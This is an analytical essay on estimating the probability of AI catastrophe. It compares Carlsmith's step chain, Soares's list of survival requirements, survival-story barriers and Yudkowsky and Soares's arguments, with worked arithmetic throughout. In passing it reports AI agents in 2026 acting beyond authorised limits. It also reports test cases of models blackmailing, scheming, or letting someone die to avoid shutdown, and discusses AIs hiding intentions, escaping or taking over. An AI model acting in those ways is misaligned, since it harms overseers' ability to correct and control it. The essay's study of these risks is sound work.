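By October 2026, the first two steps in Carlsmith's chain had largely happened. The best AI systems outperformed human experts at some demanding technical tasks and could plan and carry out long pieces of work, and companies were competing to build better ones. Whether any of them fully met his definition of an APS system was still open to argument. For someone who counts both steps as met, his 2021 figures for the remaining four give

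0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

or 9.9 percent, nearly double his original 5.1, without any change to the later steps.

Whether the later probabilities should rise as well depends on whether they already assumed the earlier steps. A forecaster who put a 40 percent probability on alignment being hard, assuming that APS systems arrive and that there are strong incentives to deploy them, has no reason to change that figure just because those assumptions came true. They might change it because of how the systems arrived, for example if they came much sooner than expected and left less time for safety research.

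Most forecasters can't be sure they conditioned so well. When a forecaster is surprised by early steps that somebody else expected, they have some reason to trust that person more about the later steps, even if they can't follow that person's reasoning. Silver had the same reason to reconsider his estimates for the later stages each time Trump survived an earlier one.

The ten reviewers' figures roughly indicate the size of this effect. With equal weight on every reviewer, the average probability that steps 3, 4 and 5 all hold is 21.8 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would instead weight each reviewer by the probability they gave to the first two steps. This raises Kokotajlo's weight from 10 to 19 percent and lowers that of David Wallace, who thought APS systems unlikely by 2070, to 2 percent. The average for steps 3 to 5 rises to 29.8 percent.

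This increase of eight points is noticeable, but much smaller than the jump from 50 to 82 percent after one step in the hard-and-easy example. Progress in capabilities doesn't separate the two sides well, because the anonymous engineer gave a 90 percent chance to APS systems arriving and Thorstad gave 75 percent, yet both put the total risk very low. Equal starting weights for ten selected people are arbitrary, so the increase is only an illustration.

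During 2026, AI agents at leading companies also acted outside the limits their developers had authorised, sometimes affecting computer systems they were not supposed to touch. Companies responded by pausing some training and testing. These events are direct evidence about the later steps.

The incidents should raise the probability of step 3, because they show that current methods don't reliably keep capable systems within their instructions. But early systems would probably break rules sometimes even if alignment is manageable, and an agent that oversteps while trying to finish a task isn't necessarily seeking lasting power. Suppose such incidents were twice as likely if alignment is hard in Carlsmith's sense as if it isn't. They would then raise the odds of step 3 from 40:60 to 80:60, or about 57 percent. If they were ten times as likely, the probability would rise to about 87 percent,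 but that assumes such incidents would hardly ever happen if alignment were manageable.

They are weaker evidence about step 4, which requires more than a trillion dollars of damage. They show how an agent could get into systems it shouldn't, which makes large-scale damage easier to imagine, but they also show developers what to guard against. It would be reasonable to raise or lower the probability of step 4 slightly.

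The pauses should lower the probability of step 5 a little. They are a mild case of early misbehaviour provoking a response, the negative link that can make a chain less likely to reach its end. But companies chose to pause and could choose to resume, and stopping some work after a limited incident is much easier than recovering control from systems that have already done enormous damage. Because the pauses were a response to the incidents, the size of the reduction depends on how likely a pause was once the incidents had happened. Suppose that likelihood was 90 percent if people would eventually stop a growing disaster, and 60 percent if they wouldn't. The probability of step 5 would then fall from 40 to about 31 percent.

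With both changes, and step 4 left at 65 percent, the product is

0.57 × 0.65 × 0.31 × 0.95 ≈ 0.109

or about 11 percent, close to the 9.9 percent from counting the first two steps as met. If the pauses reveal nothing about how people would respond to a much larger disaster, step 5 stays at 40 percent and the product is about 14 percent. If the incidents reveal nothing about alignment but the pauses are informative, it is about 8 percent. None of these assumptions brings the total near 95 percent or near zero.

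How a pause ends is more informative than the pause itself. If companies kept systems offline until outside experts confirmed that a fault was fixed, even while competitors caught up, the probability of step 5 should fall further. If they restarted because competitors were catching up, it should rise, as should the probability of any other step that depends on whether people put safety ahead of competition.

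## Many routes to catastrophe, or many conditions for safety

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the probability of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He wrote the post because people kept asking how he could be so sure of a forecast that seemed to depend on a long chain of events. He answered that survival needs many things to go right, and that catastrophe follows if any of them goes wrong. This is a disjunctive recasting, which means redescribing a catastrophe as the result of any one of several failures. If he is right, predicting ruin is like predicting that an asteroid will miss Earth, because most of the possible outcomes fit the prediction.

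He lists sixteen requirements for survival under three headings:

1. **The state of the world.** There must be some way to use an early AGI that stops the world from being destroyed, and it has to work with a system limited enough to align. A leading developer must know of this plan, accept it, and have time to carry it out. Governments must not get in the way.
2. **Technical alignment.** Researchers must work closely with the people building AGI and make real progress. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of this before they have an AGI to study. They also need either problems that many people can work on at once or a lot of time.
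3. **The developer's own conduct.** The team must care about alignment in the right way, and its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under pressure. Staff must notice warning signs and have enough influence to act on them. Nobody may break away with the technology or leak it, or leak the ideas behind it.

Soares gives no probabilities for these requirements. If they were independent and each had about an 87 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all sixteen would be about 10 percent. Someone could therefore be fairly hopeful about each requirement and still reach his conclusion.

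He doesn't multiply them, because he expects a civilisation that can meet one requirement to be better at meeting the others. He says that adding problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that humanity is competent enough to meet each requirement with 99 percent probability, and that otherwise it has almost no chance of surviving. With sixteen requirements, the chance of survival is then 0.05 × 0.99¹⁶, or about 4.3 percent. With thirty-two, it falls only to 3.6 percent.

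So his confidence comes mostly from a low opinion of human competence. His main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic, and he cites the US government's restrictions on private testing and its advice against protective equipment. That record is more mixed than he suggests, since governments also helped pay for vaccines that arrived within a year.

Soares also admits that some requirements can substitute for others. For example, a good enough technical solution might make coordination between developers unnecessary for survival, in which case a failure to coordinate wouldn't be enough to cause ruin.

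### The same claim written both ways

A bicycle needs two sound tyres, so a puncture in either one will stop it. Logicians write the general rule, one of De Morgan's laws, as

not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

This rule turns a list of requirements for survival into a list of ways to die. It also turns a chain of claims that ends in catastrophe into a list of ways to avoid it. In Carlsmith's three-step version, humanity avoids that route to catastrophe if any one of the three claims is false. His figures give a 4.6 percent chance of catastrophe and a 95.4 percent chance of avoiding it, whichever way he writes the argument.

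But the rule can't turn Carlsmith's model into Soares's, because Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what is enough to keep people safe. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the leading developer aligns its AI and, independently, a 50 percent chance that governments stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The chance of survival is 75 percent if either would save humanity, but 25 percent if both are needed. Logic can't settle whether one aligned AI could protect people from someone else's misaligned one, because that depends on facts about AI.

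The models also differ in their default, meaning what they assume will happen if an item on the list fails. Carlsmith assumes that people will nearly always be fine if one of his steps fails, and adds only a point or two for other power-seeking catastrophes. Soares assumes that ruin nearly always follows if one of his requirements fails. His assumption is a probability too, and it belongs in the calculation:

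P(ruin) ≥ P(a requirement fails) × P(ruin | a requirement fails)

If the first factor is 97 percent and the second is 60 percent, the product is about 58 percent. One reader of the post objected that Soares had left out a premise of this kind, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended the premise in reply, but it isn't in the list.

Another reader pointed out that a law of physics forbids every design for a perpetual motion machine, so nobody rules them out by listing ways they could break down. The reader saw no comparable reason for extreme confidence in AI catastrophe. A list of possible failures can make success look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out success unless at least one failure is unavoidable.

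### Four barriers, any one of which would be enough

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suppose that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity and consider four things that could prevent this over the next few thousand years. Scientific obstacles might stop anyone from building such systems (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If people do build them, the systems' goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

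Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail. Cappelen and colleagues describe five imaginary people, and the table gives the probability, in percent, that each person assigns to each barrier working if the earlier ones have failed.

| View | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Moderate optimist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.25 |
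| "Alignment fan" | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 21.6 |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 47.9 |
| Pessimist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 65.6 |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because each barrier faces serious difficulties. AI is attracting a lot of talent and money, a ban would have to bind every country racing to develop AI, AI systems might compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to become more reliable as systems become more powerful. They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. Someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity would still need to be more than 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight would work if neither plateau did, to put the risk below 5 percent.

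They also write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between the two estimates of destruction. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99 percent and the pessimist puts it at 34 percent, which differ by a factor of about three.

Bentham's Bulldog, who calls himself an optimist, used almost the same layout to get a 2.6 percent risk from misalignment, while Cappelen and colleagues use it to argue that nobody should dismiss the danger. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) says their approach reverses the usual assumption that humanity will survive. This affects the numbers as well as the tone, because their calculation treats destruction as certain once all four barriers have failed. If destruction were only 50 percent likely at that point, every figure in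 the last column would be halved.

Counting barriers is no more informative than counting steps, because a single barrier can also contain several requirements, as Soares's second heading does. Suppose a ban has a 10 percent chance of working, and alignment has an 80 percent chance of working if the ban fails. The chance of survival is then 82 percent. But if alignment needs three independent achievements that are each 80 percent likely, its chance of working drops to 51 percent, and the chance of survival drops to 56 percent.

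One barrier can also weaken another, as when successful oversight makes a ban on AI research less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because there are no deaths, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity.

### Upper and lower limits

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung points out that a list of ways to survive is probably incomplete. For example, many superhuman AI systems might hold one another in check, much as no individual person has been able to conquer everyone else. Leaving out ways to survive makes the estimated risk too high, so Dung suggests using survival stories to set an upper limit on the risk. Destruction stories would set a lower limit, because leaving out ways to be destroyed makes the estimate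 too low. If someone's lower limit is higher than their upper limit, at least one of their figures must be wrong.

A list of barriers gives an upper limit only if each barrier guarantees survival. Cappelen and colleagues partly ensure this by definition, since they count a technical plateau only if AI stays too weak to destroy humanity even in the hands of terrorists. But their definition of destruction excludes a future in which AI systems govern humanity and leave people free in their private lives. Their figures therefore aren't an upper limit for anyone who regards permanent loss of control over the future as a catastrophe.

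In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's point in principle and are happy to add a fifth story in which AI systems restrain one another. If that story had a 20 percent chance of coming true after the other four had failed, the pessimist's 65.6 percent would fall to 52.5 percent. But they doubt that the missing stories matter much. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons the friend might not, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels. They say it would be strange if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list.

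The comparison is weak because everyone knows why people miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation face superintelligence. People are also poor at noticing what a list omits. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram gave 7.8 percent to "all other problems". A new group saw the diagram without three branches that had received another 39 percent in total. This group should have given "all other problems" about 47 percent, but gave it 14 percent. Experienced mechanics also made too little allowance for the missing branches. The same error would make people trust a short list of routes to catastrophe too much.

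### Separate routes and relabelled ones

Kaj Sotala's 2018 chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* lists alternative routes at several stages of a possible AI disaster. An AI might become dangerous through a sudden jump in its abilities, or people might gradually hand power to many AI systems. An AI might escape its developers, or they might release it to make money or keep up with a rival. It might then do harm through biological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

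These alternatives make each stage more likely, but a disaster still requires at least one to work at every stage. Suppose an AI has four independent ways to get free, each with a 30 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. If it also has a 76 percent chance of finding a way to do catastrophic harm, the chance that it succeeds at both is 58 percent. But if the chance that it would try to do either is 20 percent, the overall risk is about 12 percent, and extra escape routes cannot raise it above 20 percent.

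A route to catastrophe is separate if it would stay open after the others were closed. Suppose every developer learned how to make an AI do exactly what its operator wanted. A rogue AI would no longer release a virus or attack power stations, so those two threats depend on a single condition. But a terrorist could still order an obedient AI to help design a virus, and people might keep handing decisions to reliable AI systems until nobody could take them back. Misuse and gradual loss of control are therefore separate from misalignment. Soares's failures are less separate than they look. Even a commenter who agrees that alignment is hard has pointed out that several of them depend on that difficulty.

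*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) identifies four kinds of pathway: autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. It treats each as needing to be established separately, because evidence for one link in a pathway isn't evidence for the rest. A typical path to extinction would need an initial hazard to have serious effects, spread widely, overcome attempts to stop it, become a global catastrophe, and leave survivors unable to recover. Gradual loss of control follows a different path that requires no single disaster. People transfer authority to AI systems, lose the ability to make meaningful choices, and then lose any realistic way of regaining it.

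So even a model with several routes contains chains, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for any of them. They warn that the routes interact and share weaknesses. For instance, a race between companies to release AI could make both misalignment and misuse more likely. The three outcomes they consider (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) can also overlap.

When causes overlap, adding up their risks can count the same catastrophe more than once. Suppose 20 of 100 possible futures end in catastrophe. Misaligned AI, human misuse and institutional failure all play a part in 12 of those 20, and only one of them does in each of the other 8. Adding up how often each cause is involved gives 12 × 3 + 8, or 44 percent, although the true risk is 20 percent.

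Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, gives a reason to expect this much overlap. He describes several kinds of bad outcome, including misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and a global shift towards authoritarian government, and says more than one could happen at once. If AI turns out very badly, he guesses the result will be a "hot mess", with many causes and no single decisive event. Such a future doesn't fit a simple list of routes, because each cause might not have been enough alone.

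Barak also notes that a remedy for one danger can worsen another. If governments restrict the best AI models to trusted users, they may reduce misuse but help a small group gain power. Suppose restriction leaves a 2 percent risk from misuse and an 8 percent risk from concentrated power, while open access reverses the two figures. Either policy leaves a total risk of at most 10 percent. A pessimist might add the 8 percent risk from misuse under open access to the 8 percent risk from concentrated power under restriction and get 16 percent, even though those risks belong to different policies.

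### How a longer list looks more likely

People tend to give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler made this central to their support theory in 1994. They argued that people judge an event by its description, and that a more detailed description reminds them of cases they would otherwise overlook. In one experiment, Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58 percent on average. Other students gave heart disease 22 percent, cancer 18 percent and other natural causes 33 percent, a total of 73 percent for the same deaths.

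If a list of AI disasters had the same effect, a total that should be 20 percent would come out at about 25 percent. That error is noticeable, but it couldn't bring a moderate estimate anywhere near 95 percent. Longer lists could inflate the total more. Someone who gives each of twenty independent dangers a 2 percent chance, because anything lower feels rash, must conclude that the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent. One blogger has called this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. He says that in practice people rarely do the calculation and just say that the case for some outcome is disjunctive, so nobody sees the inflated figures.

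The effect that support theory describes can also make people too optimistic. Listing ways to survive separately should make survival seem more likely, just as listing natural causes of death separately made natural deaths seem more common.

Maya Bar-Hillel's marble experiment found evidence of the opposite error. People could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, or on a single draw with a 50 percent chance of winning. Most preferred the single draw, although the seven tries gave them a 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent, chance. People tend to underestimate the chance that something will fail when they are told the probability of each failure, but their total is often too high when they have to estimate those probabilities themselves. Arguments about AI depend on such estimates, since nobody can look up the chance that a company will leak its research.

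### The charge turned round

The blogger Zack Davis used Yudkowsky's complaint about multiple stages against arguments for doom. In a fictional dialogue, a pessimist called Doomimir says that an AI's behaviour while it is weaker than humans won't show how it will behave once people can no longer correct it. He argues that if two dozen things change between those two periods, people can't expect to handle them all correctly on the first attempt.

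His opponent, Simplicia, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the right probability of success is 90 percent, and somebody divides success into twenty-four requirements. A cautious person might give each one 95 percent, which feels generous, and multiply:

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

The chance of success seems to have fallen from 90 percent to 29 percent. To get the correct 90 percent, the person would have to assign each requirement a probability of about 99.6 percent, which sounds overconfident.

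Simplicia's example is image-generating software. Training on enough pictures taught it what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go together, so developers didn't have to solve each problem separately. Before that, a sceptic could have argued that nobody could solve so many problems at once. If training an AI to behave well works in the same way, Doomimir's twenty-four problems are only one or two.

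Max Harms's example, in which a 99 percent chance of surviving each year implies a 63 percent chance of doom within the century, makes a similar point. But the total depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. If there is a 50 percent chance that the yearly risk is 2 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is zero, the chance of surviving the first year is still 99 percent, but the chance of doom within the century is only 43 percent, because in half the cases the risk is zero every year.

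Harms's arithmetic is also a warning to people who rely on a barrier to last. Cappelen and colleagues want humanity to survive for thousands of years. For a 90 percent chance of surviving even one thousand years, people would have to keep a constant yearly risk of about one in 9,500.

### When there is only one attempt

The best reply to Davis is that some requirements for safety are separate, and that people may not get a second chance to meet them. A commenter on the dialogue made part of this reply. The first image generators produced absurd pictures, and developers could improve them by trying again because a bad picture hurts nobody, but a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone who could try again.

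Second chances make an enormous difference. With twenty-four independent requirements, each 95 percent likely to be met, the chance of meeting them all at the first attempt is 29 percent. If developers can detect a failure and have two more tries at each requirement, with the same chance each time, the figure becomes

(1 − 0.05³)²⁴ ≈ 0.997

or 99.7 percent. Doomimir's argument therefore needs both halves of his claim, that there are many separate requirements and that experience with weaker systems won't count as practice.

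Engineers sometimes meet many requirements on the first attempt. The James Webb Space Telescope worked even though NASA had counted 344 single points of failure, any of which could have ruined the mission, and the telescope was too far away for astronauts to repair. If the failures were independent, a 90 percent chance of success required an average risk of no more than about one in 3,300 at each point. But the engineers understood the physics and had spent years testing parts on the ground in conditions similar to those in space. Alignment researchers can't test a system capable of defeating humanity in conditions where it couldn't do so, at least not without the system being able to tell those conditions from ones where it could.

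Another commenter on Davis's dialogue questioned whether people get only one attempt, suggesting that the critical moment might keep moving further away. An AI that could overpower today's defences might be harmless against those in place ten years from now, so developers could keep learning from failures they survived. This would require defences to improve at least as fast as AI does.

Some of the requirements on Soares's list are separate, and others are linked. Security and technical skill are separate, because a company with an excellent method of alignment could still lose its lead if a thief stole its software. But whether its staff care about alignment, whether they notice warning signs and whether they have enough influence to act on them all depend on how well the company is run. If all sixteen requirements were independent and each was 80 percent likely to be met, the chance of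 meeting them all would be 2.8 percent. If they reduced to four independent requirements, each still 80 percent likely, the chance would be 41 percent.

Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, doesn't address that difference. He argues that the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title would be true even if more than 95 percent of their specific arguments were wrong, because people must solve many hard, independent problems at once. But Soares says the problems are correlated, and wrong arguments would leave fewer problems to solve. If nineteen of twenty supposed problems didn't exist, and people had a 50 percent chance of solving the last one, the risk would be 50 percent. Catastrophe would be nearly certain only if that last problem were almost impossible to solve in time.

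## Whether a forecast of AI catastrophe can rest on one general claim

Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it is aiming for. If that is enough to predict catastrophe, they need neither a long chain of steps nor a list of requirements like the one Soares gave in 2022.

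The mathematics behind this is sound. If the future must take exactly one of several paths, the probability of an event E is

P(E) = P(path 1) × P(E | path 1) + P(path 2) × P(E | path 2) + …

If an outcome E is at least 99 percent likely on every path, then P(E) is at least 99 percent, even if there are a million equally likely paths and nobody knows which one the world is on. The forecaster needs only one general claim, that nearly all paths lead to E, and good evidence for it.

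Yudkowsky was already using the argument in 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he wrote that he could predict the result of Garry Kasparov's chess game because he knew Kasparov was trying to win and expected him to be strong enough to succeed. He also imagined a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky didn't know. He couldn't predict any of the turns, but he was confident they would reach the airport.

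### Easy calls and hard calls

The introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* turns this into a rule about forecasting. A hard call is a prediction that small changes in circumstances could upset, and an easy call is one that holds whichever path events take. A person who drops an ice cube into hot water can't say where any molecule will be ten minutes later, but can say that the ice will melt. In such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "we know where almost all paths lead", a line that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*

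Adler's review, also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares treat as hard calls: when somebody will build superintelligence, whether that will take a new kind of AI, and what steps it would take to defeat humanity. Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found that Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to much bigger claims than a chess result. They think it is an easy call that artificial minds will surpass human ones, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, that it would not dutifully serve its makers, and that it would use the Earth in a way that left no survivors.

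Yudkowsky and Soares offer hope by citing an easy call that failed. In 1972 almost anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose plane broke up in the air, would die, but she lived. They also say that their book's title doesn't express complete certainty. *The title is reasonable*, a blog post defending the book, quotes their explanation that they mean it as someone would mean "You'll die!" when a friend is about to drink poison.

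Quirk objects that the comparison with physics implies a confidence close to that of a natural law. This matters because in physics and in the lottery, another of the book's examples, people know how probable the paths are as well as how many there are. If lottery players choose six numbers from 49, there are about 14 million combinations, and the draw makes them all equally likely, so one ticket has about a one in 14 million chance of winning the jackpot. Physicists have a well-tested theory of how to weight the possible arrangements of molecules in a glass of water.

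### How many premises are left

For AI, the general claim would be that most goals a powerful system might have leave no place for people, that training doesn't reliably select the exceptions, and that a much more capable system gets its way. This has the form of an impossibility bound, except that the event it excludes is a good outcome. Once somebody builds a superintelligence, people avoid catastrophe only if its goals leave room for them or if it fails to get its way:

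P(no catastrophe) ≤ P(its goals leave room for people) + P(it fails to get its way)

To show by this argument that the left-hand side is below 5 percent, someone must show that the two probabilities on the right add up to less than 5 percent. This requires excluding two conditions, whereas an ordinary impossibility bound requires excluding only one.

Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, wrote a short version in 2023. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he says the core concern fits into a tweet. It still contains four claims:

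1. AI that can do science and engineering will probably become vastly better at them than people.
2. This will give it a decisive advantage over people.
3. Nobody is on track to know how to aim such an AI at the goals they intend.
4. AIs with other goals tend to have a reason to take control of all resources.

Bensinger also gives ten longer reasons. Most of them, including the opacity of current systems, the poor record of complex software, and the lack of progress on alignment, support the third claim. He says the risk can be high even if some of the ten are false, so they don't form a chain of ten steps. The forecast depends more on the four claims in the tweet. Someone who is 95 percent sure of catastrophe on the basis of these four claims alone can allow at most a 5 percent chance that at least one of them is false.

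The first claim has the most evidence. Bensinger points out that evolution never selected human brains for astrophysics or higher mathematics, while engineers can optimise an AI for them directly and run it on more computers. Within about a year, Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest. He adds that speed, mathematical ability or better hardware might each be enough to put an AI ahead. This is good evidence that AI can surpass people, though it doesn't show how quickly or by how much it would do so in every science.

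The second claim is more doubtful. Adler reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and do a lot of damage. But Lee doubts that it could cause extinction, partly because he thinks great intelligence matters less than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

The third claim is about what people will learn, so no law of nature can establish it. *The title is reasonable* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares on workshops that MIRI held about corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct its mistakes. The mathematicians who attended, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, didn't find a really good idea. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory. Even they don't consider alignment impossible, since they believe people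 could solve it with enough attempts.

The wording of their thesis makes the third claim easier to defend, because the thesis assumes both methods like today's and something like the present understanding of AI. *The title is reasonable* therefore argues that people who expect that understanding to improve dramatically don't disagree with the thesis. That is fair, but the assumption makes the thesis less useful as a forecast. The thesis doesn't apply if researchers learn how to aim AI before anybody builds a superintelligence, so anyone predicting what will happen still has to estimate the chance of that.

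For the fourth claim, Bensinger imagines choosing a plan at random, weighted only by length, from all the plans that would accomplish an extremely ambitious task, such as running a fast simulation of a human brain. He thinks carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone, because a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. On this view, the danger comes from the difficulty of the task, so an AI doesn't need to be conscious or malicious to be dangerous. But he concedes in a footnote that a random choice of plan isn't a particularly good model of machine learning.

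None of these four claims is as well supported as the energy balance for burning air. That calculation gave a safety factor of 1.6, but Bensinger has no comparable figure for how far an AI's advantage exceeds what it would need, or how far training falls short of what safety requires. A critic can therefore accept that all his reasons are evidence of danger and still not know whether they justify a 30 percent or a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

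### Testing the chess comparison

Chess players have measured their skill gaps. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings and a draw counts as half a point. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating is 2882. Against a club player rated 1600, his expected score is about 99.9 percent. A huge number of recorded games lies behind that prediction. Nobody can calculate an equivalent for humanity against a superintelligence, because they have never played.

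The two sides in an ordinary chess game start with equal forces. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a blogger played Stockfish after removing some of its pieces. Without its queen, Stockfish had 30 points of material to the blogger's 39, and the blogger won by trading pieces until the advantage was overwhelming. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, the blogger lost one game and won the next. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with nearly all the world's weapons, factories and power stations, so we can't tell who would win just from knowing which side is smarter.

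One reader of the experiment pointed out, though, that an AI, unlike a chess program, might hide that it is competing and wait to start until it has more resources. That would weaken the human advantage in resources, but it adds another requirement to the forecast, since the AI would have to hide its intentions long enough to gain those resources.

Chess also has fixed rules and no hidden information. Another reader argued that the real world is so uncertain that greater intelligence may help only on average, over a very long time, and might not decide a single contest for control of the world. Even an extremely intelligent forecaster would struggle to predict the weather a year ahead. The same reader added that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it, so a powerful AI might be able to avoid the problem. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial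 Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala concluded that the limits on prediction are real but don't much restrict what AI could do in practice. He may well be right, but that wouldn't show that an AI would win on its first attempt.

The comparison with chess fails most clearly over goals. In chess, a win for one player is a loss for the other, and Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's result because he knew Kasparov's aim "within the confines of the chess board". But he and Soares say that the preferences of a mature AI would be practically impossible to predict. The chess example therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, but not the claim that this would be bad for people. In Yudkowsky's second example, a friend driving him to the airport is as sure to succeed as Kasparov, but the friend's success helps Yudkowsky by getting him to his flight.

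### Counting possible goals

Yudkowsky and Soares use a counting argument to show that a superintelligence would oppose people even though nobody can predict its goals. An AI could want very many things, and few of them would be best achieved in a world where people live well. They conclude that an AI whose goal nobody chose will almost certainly want something incompatible with human survival.

The conclusion depends on how training weights the goals. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and only one is safe. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of a safe AI is one in 1,000. If training favours the safe goal over each of the others by a factor of w, the chance is

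w / (w + 999)

This is about 1 percent when w is 10, 50 percent when w is 999, and 90 percent when w is about 9,000, although the number of unsafe goals is the same in every case.

Training does favour some results enormously. Suppose a neural network has to learn a yes-or-no rule about objects with ten features, each present or absent. There are 1,024 possible objects, and the network sees the right answers for 1,000 of them. More than 16 million rules fit all the examples it has seen but disagree about the other 24. If training chose among these rules at random, the chance of getting at least 20 of the 24 right would be less than one in 1,000. Yet networks often do very well on examples they haven't seen, because training strongly favours some rules. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in 2024 in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, arguing that the same kind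 of counting would prove that neural networks can't generalise at all.

This defeats the argument if it rests on counting alone, but it doesn't show that the goals training favours are safe. The network in the example does well on new objects because they follow the same rule as the old ones. A superintelligence would meet situations quite unlike its training, including the chance to take power and keep it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference between what an AI pursues and what its training rewarded could become a large one once the AI can invent new options. He compared this to what happened with the human taste for sugar after people invented fast food.

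In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also address the success of today's systems at prediction. They accept that good predictors end up giving similar answers. Any AI that gets good at predicting a webcam's view of the sky will expect it to be blue, grey or dark, but not plaid, because wrong predictions can be corrected against the actual sky. Developers have no comparable way to correct an AI's hidden goals, because they can reward only what it does, and several goals may lead to the same behaviour. So the argument needs evidence about which of these goals training favours, and neither counting possible goals nor success at prediction provides it.

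Yudkowsky thinks ignorance supports his forecast. In a conversation that Bensinger quotes, he told Aryeh Englander that the less people trust arguments about the future, the more they should expect the solar system to end up in a random arrangement, and that almost none of the possible arrangements contain humans. He compared building superintelligence to launching a rocket at the Moon, which engineers are more likely to miss if they don't really understand rockets.

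If Yudkowsky is right, doubt about his argument would hardly lower his estimate, because catastrophe would be nearly certain even if the argument failed. But this again relies on counting possibilities, this time arrangements of matter instead of goals. Someone who has no idea what a new government will do doesn't expect it to rearrange the country's atoms at random. Englander replied that he was unsure whether a rocket was the right comparison, and that many of the alternatives imply a lower risk. Yudkowsky answered that any world would have optimists, even a doomed one, so their existence can't reassure him. He is right, but if optimists are as likely to appear in a doomed world as in a safe one, their existence isn't evidence of doom either. It also gives no reason to dismiss their arguments.

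### Whether present systems are evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have no theory that anyone can test on existing AI. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, and they open by saying that critics accuse them of endangering the world with their work. They therefore have an interest in whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right, though their arguments don't depend on that interest.

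Barnett and colleagues object first to the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like learning in a human brain. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too, so in their view people often do get what they train for.

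Yudkowsky and Soares cite several cases of AI misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives". Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests, other models chose to let someone die to avoid being shut down, and xAI's Grok praised itself as "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are human and rare. The first point is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but a superintelligence with an ordinary human appetite for power could also be catastrophic. Rarity doesn't rule out catastrophe either, because a system that controlled the world would need to misbehave seriously only once to cause one.

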